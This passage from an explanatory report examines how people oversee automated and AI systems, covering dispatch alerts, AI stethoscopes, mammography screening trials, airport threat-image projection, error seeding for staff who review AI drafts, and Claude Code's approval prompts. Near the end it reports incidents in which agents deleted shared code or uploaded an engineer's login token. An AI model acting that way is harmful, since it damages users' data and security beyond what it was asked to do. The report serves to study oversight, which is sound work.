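| When the alert is right, dispatchers recognise at least as many arrests as they would without it | 93.1% with the alert, 90.5% without | Mostly, since a fall of more than 2 points is unlikely |
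| The alert does not delay recognition | About 1.7 minutes in both groups | Yes, on average |
| When the alert is wrong, dispatchers do not act on it in a harmful way | The researchers excluded false alerts from the comparison | No |
| When no alert appears, dispatchers still check for an arrest | The trial randomised only calls with an alert | No |
| When the model is down, dispatchers work as well as before | The model missed a quarter of calls, but the trial does not report how many arrests dispatchers recognised on them | No |

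Finally, the author records the doubts, including those about the two claims that seem well supported. Both claims would be true even if dispatchers ignored every alert, so the trial suggests that the alert is harmless when it is right, but not that it is useful. A centre that wants to justify the extra work needs a separate claim about benefit, which the trial does not support.

The trial may also not reflect routine use. Dispatchers had agreed to take part and presumably knew that the software was hiding some alerts, so they had a good reason not to treat a blank screen as reassurance. In routine use that reason would disappear, although a blank screen could still mean that the servers were down. A simple status light would help with outages, but not with arrests that the model misses.

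The centre could fill one of the gaps using records it probably already has. In the trial, dispatchers saw 2,122 false alerts, and another 2,161 were hidden from them. If they sent a full response more often when they saw the false alert than when it was hidden, the alert was misleading them. The published analysis combines the two groups, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

The other gaps need new tests. Actors could play callers in a simulated call centre, much as nuclear plants use simulated faults. Some calls would describe an arrest without triggering an alert, and others would come during an outage. Sujan and colleagues planned to test the system in simulation before any live use, measuring how quickly operators recognised an arrest and acted, and how heavy they found the workload.

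On this evidence, the centre should not make the alert permanent yet. Three of the five claims have no support, and the alert has no proven benefit to weigh against those gaps. Someone else might accept more risk, and Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as acceptably safe. They suggest that a safety case serve the more modest purpose of making the risks explicit. That helps only if the author examines the doubts as thoroughly as the supporting evidence, and a supplier that writes its own case has little incentive to do so.

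The Welsh safety case was unfinished when the University of York last described its progress in *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*. Researchers at York have continued to develop the method. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a safety case should cover the whole system in which people use an AI, not just the model.

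### An AI stethoscope that doctors stopped using

Copenhagen's dispatchers saw the alert automatically, but a family doctor has to choose to use an AI stethoscope, so an accurate device can also make no difference because it goes unused. The TRICORDER trial tested such a stethoscope in 205 UK practices. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms check for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), and valve disease.

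In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscope and training, and 109 to continue as usual. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices given the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The difference could be due to chance, but the stethoscope is unlikely to have increased the rate by more than about 2%.

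Doctors and other staff in those practices used the device for 12,725 examinations over the year, about 13 per user, covering fewer than 2% of the practices' registered patients. Use also declined in some practices. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker explains that the stethoscope added steps to an appointment and did not work well with the electronic patient records. A SEIPS study beforehand might have found both problems, since they concern tasks and tools.

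The team also compared patients whom doctors had examined using the stethoscope with those they had not. Patients examined with it were about twice as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure and three times as likely to be newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Newspapers and broadcasters had already presented the trial as a success in August 2025, and StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) quotes the Guardian's report of the twofold figure for heart failure.

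That comparison is weaker evidence because doctors chose whom to examine. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* describes the examined patients as people with symptoms. A doctor who suspects heart failure is more likely both to use the stethoscope and to order the tests that confirm the diagnosis.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a practice has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are breathless. Doctors will diagnose heart failure in 10% of the breathless patients and 1% of the others, whether or not they use a stethoscope. They use one on 500 of the breathless patients and 1,500 of the others.

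| | Examined with the stethoscope | Not examined |
|---|---|---|
| Breathless patients | 500 | 500 |
| Other patients | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Heart failure diagnoses | 65 (3.3%) | 125 (1.6%) |

A useless device appears to double the rate of diagnosis. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing patients of similar age and health, but they can't easily match patients on a doctor's unrecorded suspicion. Randomly assigning practices to receive the stethoscope avoids the problem, because the two groups should have had similar patients to begin with. The results also include doctors who didn't use the device, so they show what a health service would get if it handed out stethoscopes in the same way.

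Despite the randomised result, the stethoscope may still help doctors who use it. There were so few examinations that even a large benefit might be hard to see in the practice totals. A trial could test this by adapting the Copenhagen design, with the stethoscope recording every examination but showing its result for only a random half. The doctor's choice of patient would then no longer affect the comparison.

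## Breast screening: a randomised trial of the whole reading process

In the stethoscope trial, practices received a device and doctors decided whether to use it. Researchers in southern Sweden tested a bigger change in breast screening, in which an AI system also determined how many radiologists looked at each woman's X-rays.

Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, so radiologists look through hundreds of normal breast X-rays, called mammograms, for a few early tumours. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish region the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion, while in Germany the two work independently. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

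In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a small gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. When researchers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of these cases. Interval cancers are therefore the best available count of what screening missed, but collecting them takes about two years.

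### One reader or two

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the images and what the system showed them.

| Score | Radiologists | Shown on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
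| 10 | Two | The score, then marks, with a flag on the riskiest 1% |

Radiologists first read the images with the marks hidden, then turned the marks on at the end. Hiding the marks was a mild form of cognitive forcing, but the score was visible from the start. Lång and colleagues showed the score early because they wanted to use a bias that designers usually try to prevent. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring images if they knew that cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones.

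The trial also changed some rules for radiologists, who had to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

After staff had taken the X-rays, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women to the AI process or to standard double reading. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. The 16 radiologists each rolled a die before every session to decide which group's images to read, so the same people read images from both groups.

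Because single reading might miss cancers, the team planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been 3 per 1,000 or lower, but it was 6.1 per 1,000.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the data on interval cancers.

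| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

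Radiologists using the AI process found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI placed in the riskiest 1%, so they were not simply following its ratings.

The result for interval cancers is weaker than some reports suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the AI process would not raise the rate by more than 20%. They succeeded, but they did not show that it lowers the rate.

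Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that would have appeared at the next screening or later, and some may be due to chance. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be overdiagnosed, although the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade type in the milk ducts. The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers were found early, because the AI group should then have fewer left to find.

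### A second look in Germany

In the German study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose to use AI viewing software from the company Vara. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

This software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases. It also had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% that the AI rated most suspicious. Radiologists first read these without any prompt. If they judged one normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to look again. They could then change their judgement or keep it.

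Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 examinations and changed their judgement on 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

The alert appears only after a radiologist has judged an examination normal, so it can't lead them to dismiss a suspicion. The main risk is an unnecessary recall, and 337 of the 541 women recalled did not have cancer. About 38% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 15% of all recalls in the study. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 examinations on which radiologists rejected the alert were of women with cancer, but follow-up over two to three years should show this.

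Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They estimate that radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

These figures depend on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used Vara's software to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, for practical reasons such as the software's initial lack of a zoom function. This left the comparison group with more of the women likely to have cancer, so the team had to change its planned analysis.

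| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubles the estimated benefit in cancer detection and turns an estimated increase in recalls into a small decrease. It gives more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal. The results held up when the team tested the method in simulations and with other statistical models.

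Even so, as with the stethoscope, a correction can't account for unrecorded reasons for a choice, such as how difficult an image looked to the radiologist. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random. PRAIM is better evidence of how the software performs across many clinics, machines and radiologists, but weaker evidence that the software caused the improvement. Vara also took part in the research.

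### Radiologists misled by wrong scores

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's suggestion, but the researchers had chosen these ratings themselves and made some of them wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, covers the experiment. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

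| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Five radiology societies cite this result in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* as a reason to study how people and AI interact.

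Experience may protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a bulge, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable instead of 63%, while the rate for very experienced readers did not change. With so few readers, one or two cautious people could have produced that difference.

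Dratsch's experiment exaggerates the danger in some ways. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a usable screening system would be, no patient was at risk, and no second radiologist checked the answers. The experiment also didn't measure how radiologists performed without suggestions, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

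### How both results can be true

MASAI measured the average effect of a process in which the AI was usually right, while Dratsch measured what happens when the AI is wrong. A process can do well on average and still do badly when the AI is wrong, as happened with the aid in Skitka's flight task. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI gives 850 of them a high score and 150 a low one. The split below is invented, but the totals are close to MASAI's.

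| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI score high (850 cancers) | 665 | 765 |
| AI score low (150 cancers) | 75 | 40 |
| All 1,000 cancers | 740 (74%) | 805 (80.5%) |

Radiologists with AI find 65 more cancers overall than radiologists without it, but only about half as many of the cancers to which the AI gives a low score. Women with these low-scored cancers would have been better off without the AI.

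Total detection and the interval cancer rate show whether the process works on average. To see whether low scores mislead radiologists, researchers need to compare how many low-scoring cancers radiologists find with and without the AI. The published MASAI results do not include this comparison, because the AI did not analyse the standard group's images during the trial. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms for later analysis, so researchers could still run the AI on the standard group's images and make the comparison.

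PRAIM offers a hint, because its software scored every woman's examination, including those that radiologists read without AI. Among examinations that the AI called normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (0.23 per 1,000). That looks like the pattern in the invented table, but the numbers of cancers are very small and nobody has adjusted the rates for differences between the groups. Radiologists in both groups also sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference, which suggests that those with AI were not simply accepting its result. But they spent a median of only 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on one with neither a normal tag nor a safety-net warning.

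Wrongly high scores matter too, because they can cause needless recalls. False alarms were nearly equal in MASAI's two groups, which is reassuring. Lång and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores and marks did not cause harmful automation bias, but false alarms can't show whether a low score led a radiologist to overlook a tumour.

### What the trials cannot separate

MASAI introduced several changes together. The AI scored the images, radiologists saw the scores before reading and the marks afterwards, most women had one reader instead of two, and less experienced radiologists could not read alone. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes, so it doesn't show how much of the 29% came from the algorithm, from the order in which radiologists saw its output, or from the way the process allocated readers. A hospital that buys the same software but shows the marks immediately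 is using a process that MASAI did not test.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI acted as an independent reader and could send a case to the consensus meeting. One radiologist with the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, compared with 29% more in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest this might be because MASAI's radiologists could use the scores and marks, but the two trials also used different software, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

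*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, averages the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using the average because the studies were designed to answer different questions. To find out which parts of the reading process matter, researchers would have to vary them within one trial, for example by hiding the AI score from a random half of the radiologists until they had recorded a first judgement.

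The effect may also change as radiologists get used to the AI. In MASAI, detection with AI was 20% higher at the safety check and 29% higher by the end. The difference between these figures could be chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. More trust helps while the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that good results could eventually lead to over-reliance.

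### After an update or a change of population

MASAI tested one version of Transpara with one make of X-ray machine, at one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital that changes any of these needs to check whether the result still applies.

Updates can change what a score means. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of one system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that installed the newer version would send more cancers to two readers, but these results don't show that the software had become better at finding the cancers people miss.

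A change of population or equipment can have a similar effect without any update. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 British sites, its scores differed from those in earlier data and the team had to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

In a process like MASAI's, such a shift would change staffing across the service. Suppose a hospital screens 50,000 women a year and 7.2% get a score of 10, as in the trial. Two radiologists then read the examinations of those 3,600 women. If the share falls to 4% after an update, 1,600 of those women lose their second reader, even though the hospital hasn't changed its rules. If it rises to 12%, radiologists must read another 2,400 examinations twice.

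The hospital should therefore run a new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes before using it, and compare how many women and how many cancers get each score. After the switch, it can follow the scores weekly and the recall rate monthly. During MASAI, the team watched for the recall rate falling below the clinic's earlier average of 2.1%, which could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. The detection rate takes longer to become reliable, and the interval cancer rate takes years, by which time the software may have changed again. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its software ten times and the AI models within it three times.

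These checks cover the software better than the people using it. Radiologists learn where a particular version tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge misleading. The hospital could add a small reading test like Dratsch's, in which some scores are deliberately wrong, and repeat it after major updates.

### Skill after months of working with AI

People who use AI may also get worse at doing the task without it, because they have had less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works.

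Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI and compared the three months before the system arrived with the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the system arrived and 22.4% after. A drop of 6 percentage points would matter to patients, because people whose doctors find fewer adenomas have a higher risk of bowel cancer later.

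The study was observational, so it can't establish that the AI caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and anything else that changed at the centres, such as busier schedules, could also have lowered the rate. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the marks they had got used to.

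Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
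| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors were clearly better or worse than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. But a rough calculation from the published confidence interval suggests that experienced doctors could have lost up to about 5 percentage points. Some inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

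Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Both results could be right if the loss disappears once doctors stop using AI. That would still be a problem for a hospital that intends to keep its AI, because its doctors would be in the same situation as the Polish doctors whenever the system failed.

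MASAI's radiologists were in a similar position, since random assignment had them alternate between sessions with and without AI. If using the AI had weakened their unassisted reading, the standard group's results would have suffered and the AI process would have looked better than it was. There is no sign of this, because the standard group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 matched the region's rate before the trial. But the trial also gave every radiologist regular practice without AI, which they would lose in routine use. A hospital could keep some of that practice by having radiologists read a random sample of mammograms without AI each month, while a colleague reads the same images with AI so that every woman still gets an AI-assisted reading. The unassisted readings would also show whether the radiologists' own detection rate was falling.

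## Airport baggage screening: inserting known threats during live work

An airport may never learn what its security officers missed, whereas a breast-screening service learns about missed cancers after about two years. A passenger who gets a knife past the officers has no reason to report it. Many airports therefore measure detection by adding pictures of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images that officers check during normal shifts.

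According to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, an officer decides within seconds whether a bag is harmless or needs a second search, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives. The images are hard to read. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they use artificial colours to show how dense objects are and roughly what they are made of, and that bags have no regular layout to guide an officer's search. At some airports, software also marks areas that may contain explosives.

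### Why people miss rare threats

Real bombs are so rare that most officers will never see one, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues using artificial baggage images, in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect, which also occurs among radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

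*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there" (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may overstate the shift. On the other hand, in most of the studies, targets appeared in 2–5% of images, and real threats are far rarer.

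The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. If 98 images in 100 are harmless, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which would explain the larger shift.

Researchers have had little success in preventing these misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists measures that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was interrupting normal work with short bursts of images in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

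### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) inserts images of known threats into an officer's ordinary screening work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a version that merges a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a handgun, with the image of a randomly chosen passenger's bag. The system matches the colours and brightness so that the threat appears to lie among the bag's contents. The officer gets no warning and either stops the bag or clears it. A message then reveals the inserted threat, and the system records a hit or a miss.

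If officers cannot see the bags themselves, an airport can instead insert a complete stored image of a bag with a threat inside. The European Union's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015) allows both methods. The regulation is still in force, and the European Union (2026) amended it in March. The table gives its main TIP requirements as adopted in 2015, with a likely reason for each.

| Requirement | What could otherwise happen |
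|---|---|
| Officers get no sign of an insertion until the message appears | They would look harder only at those images |
| Threats appear all over the image, not in a fixed place | They would learn where to look |
| Officers should not see the same complete bag image twice within 12 months | They would remember it |
| A message follows each hit, each miss, and each response to an image with no insertion | They would not learn from misses, or know that a suspicious object was really in the bag |
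| Officers log in individually, and the system can store results for at least 12 months | Nobody could follow an officer's performance over time |
| The national authority monitors the settings and the image library | Outdated or unrealistic images would make the scores meaningless |

Officers get feedback on threats and false alarms, but no message when they correctly clear an ordinary bag. This avoids a stream of "nothing there" messages, which seems to make people less willing to stop a bag.

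At many airports under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they can screen bags again. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that US officers must also take remedial training if their monthly score falls below a set standard. The US government restricts access to the results, so outsiders can't easily check how well the system works.

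### Inserted threats help people find similar threats

Becker and colleagues tested whether inserting known targets helps people find the targets that weren't inserted. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no clear change in false alarms.

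Later experiments had two targets, T and O. When every insertion contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. When one letter appeared in 80% of the insertions, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a rise that could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they saw more often, which may explain the difference.

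An airport that inserts mostly guns may therefore get officers who are good at finding guns. Bombs are a harder problem because, as *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (2026) points out, homemade devices vary widely and people can build them into ordinary laptops and phones. Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could insert every kind of threat often enough. But they deliberately chose letters with no features in common, and they think a varied set of weapons might prompt people to look for weapons in general. Nobody seems to have tested this.

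The benefit may also be smaller at an airport because insertions are less frequent there. In the first experiment, insertions raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Airport Suppliers' *Security Training & Consultancy*, an undated commercial notice, describes a rule requiring at least 80 insertions in four months, or about one per working day. Becker and colleagues do cite research in which airports with TIP detected more threats than airports without it, but the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways.

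### Insertions that look wrong

Officers can sometimes recognise an inserted threat. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 insertions from the airport's machines. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because the object was in an impossible position, such as through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would have left it there, as with a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for insertions among loose items in trays and 8% for those in bags.

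Officers at this European airport caught 88% of insertions on average. If they had caught every unrealistic one, they would have caught only about 82% of the rest. Real threats may be even harder to detect. *Individual differences* cites a report that baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of targets. That figure comes from a different setting, so it can't be compared directly with the 88%, but it is a good reason not to treat a TIP score as the detection rate for real threats.

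The scores are more useful for comparing officers, since those who do better on TIP also do better on a certification test. The airport could make insertions more realistic by putting more of them in bags. But Riz à Porta and colleagues would keep some in trays, because officers might otherwise pay less attention to trays and miss real threats there.

### Officers who stop believing the alarm

When software marks possible explosives, officers have to decide whether to trust each alarm. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport officers on a simulated screening task and varied how reliable the software's alarms were. In one condition, where the software raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, officers ignored about half of the correct alarms on targets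 that were hard to see.

This can make officers and software together perform worse than the software alone. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 well-hidden bombs, and officers find three of the ten it misses. If they ignore half the correct alarms, they stop only 48 bombs. Bombs are so rare at real airports that almost every alarm is false, which gives officers even more reason to ignore alarms.

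One remedy is to send every bag with an alarm to a second search instead of letting the officer decide. An earlier study, *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, found that this detected more explosives than letting officers dismiss alarms on the screen. It also caused slightly more false alarms, but the researchers considered the level acceptable. Where fewer than half of the alarms are correct, Hügli and colleagues recommend giving officers clear instructions on how to respond.

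Newer detection software poses a similar choice. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) compared inspectors with an AI model on 33,819 security images, using an expert's review to determine which was right. The totals below are calculated from its published counts.

| | Inspectors | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited items found | 7,787 of 8,627 (90%) | 8,288 of 8,627 (96%) |
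| Harmless images rejected | 1,224 of 25,192 (5%) | 4,952 of 25,192 (20%) |

The model found 840 items that inspectors missed, and inspectors found 339 that the model missed. If staff had opened every bag that either rejected, they would have found all 8,627 items in the counts, but they would also have opened 5,697 harmless bags, more than four times as many as with inspectors alone. The counts have no category for items that both missed, so the true detection rates may be lower. About a quarter of the images contained something prohibited, so the results are weak evidence about rare threats.

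The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) plans a paper on using TIP with software that detects prohibited items, and another on "image on alarm", in which officers presumably see only the images that the software has flagged. Officers would then never see an inserted gun that the software missed, so airports would need to test the software and the officers separately as well as together. Members of ECAC's training group also considered research into the side effects of false or missed alarms (*Training Task Force addresses emerging training challenges and sets 2026 priorities*, 2026).

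### Seeding errors for people who review AI output

Any organisation whose staff review AI output can do something similar by placing seeded test cases, which have known answers, in their normal work. A software company could plant dangerous commands among those its programmers are asked to approve. The retailer with the complaints assistant could plant wrong drafts, such as the one that refused a refund for the faulty kettle.

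The best source of seeded errors is the assistant's own record of mistakes, because invented errors tend to be too obvious. Someone who knows the refund rules should confirm that each seeded draft is wrong and that an employee could discover this from the information available. The retailer can then ask a few employees to pick out the seeded drafts from a mixed set. If they can, the drafts are too easy to recognize as tests, like a gun on top of a purse. The set should also include correct drafts that look odd, because otherwise an employee who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

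The retailer could plant an error in the draft reply to a real complaint. This looks natural but could send a real customer a wrong refusal, so the software must hold the reply, reveal the error, and give the employee the original draft to check. Alternatively, the retailer could invent the whole complaint. This puts no customer at risk, but the complaint needs matching records, because an employee who looks up the order and finds nothing will know it is a test. The invented case is safer where a mistake could cause serious harm. Either way, the retailer should leave these drafts out of its business figures.

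**Setting the frequency.** Suppose an employee checks 100 drafts a day, two of which are wrong. Adding one seeded error a day would produce 60 results in 60 working days and raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 3%. Adding five a day would produce 60 results in 12 days but raise the share to nearly 7%.

The second schedule gives faster results, but employees who expect more errors will probably look harder and catch more of them. The score then overstates how well they would do without the test. The retailer could address this by seeding errors permanently at a steady rate, so that it measures employees under their normal working conditions. The extra attention would then be a benefit, provided employees don't also start rejecting more correct drafts. Warning employees that errors are common may not have the same effect. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect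 Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations affect people's searches differently depending on whether they come from experience or from instructions.

**Protecting staff.** The notice from Airport Suppliers gives a pass mark of 75% on at least 80 insertions. An officer who catches 80% in the long run would still fall below that mark by chance about one time in ten. With three assessments a year, the officer would have more than a one-in-four chance of failing at least once. Extra training is a reasonable response to a result this uncertain, but a pay cut or dismissal is not. Punishment would also encourage employees to look for test cases and warn each other about them. The retailer should tell staff that it inserts test errors, show them each one they miss, and limit who can see individual scores. If most employees miss the same error, the screen or the workload is more likely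 to be at fault than the employees.

### What sixty catches can establish

If an employee catches all *n* independent seeded errors, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the same formula as for nuclear crews that all pass. This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Errors seeded, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
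| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Sixty catches therefore support a miss rate below about 5%. If the employee misses one of the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

The retailer could reach 60 errors sooner by giving 20 employees three each, but the result would describe the group's average, not each employee's performance. An employee who misses half of all errors still has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The results must also be independent. If all 60 errors were copies of the kettle error, they would mostly test whether the employee remembered the first one.

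The limit applies only to the kinds of error the retailer seeded. Suppose wrong refund policies make up 80% of the assistant's real mistakes, and the rest are promises the retailer can't keep, such as a delivery date. If the retailer seeds only policy errors and an employee catches all 60, the employee could still be missing every false promise. The limit on the overall miss rate would then be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%. To lower that limit, the retailer would have to seed false promises too. It would also have to add new kinds of error whenever an update changes the mistakes the assistant makes.

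## Claude Code: measuring whether people catch dangerous commands

Programmers who work with AI agents, like baggage officers, have to spot rare dangers among mostly harmless items. An agent is an AI system that does a job in many steps, using other software. Claude Code, an agent from the US company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Nearly everything it proposes is harmless, but one wrong command can delete a database or publish a password.

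By default, the agent originally asked for permission before running any command or changing any file, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". If a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, for example, it can read the project's files freely, but before it changes one or reruns the test, it stops and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow the action. The programmer can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and tell the software not to ask about such commands again.

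The principle is that a person should decide before an action takes effect. Checking only the finished work can miss harmful actions that leave no trace in it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can delete data or expose a password while writing code that looks good. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster.

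### Users approve almost everything

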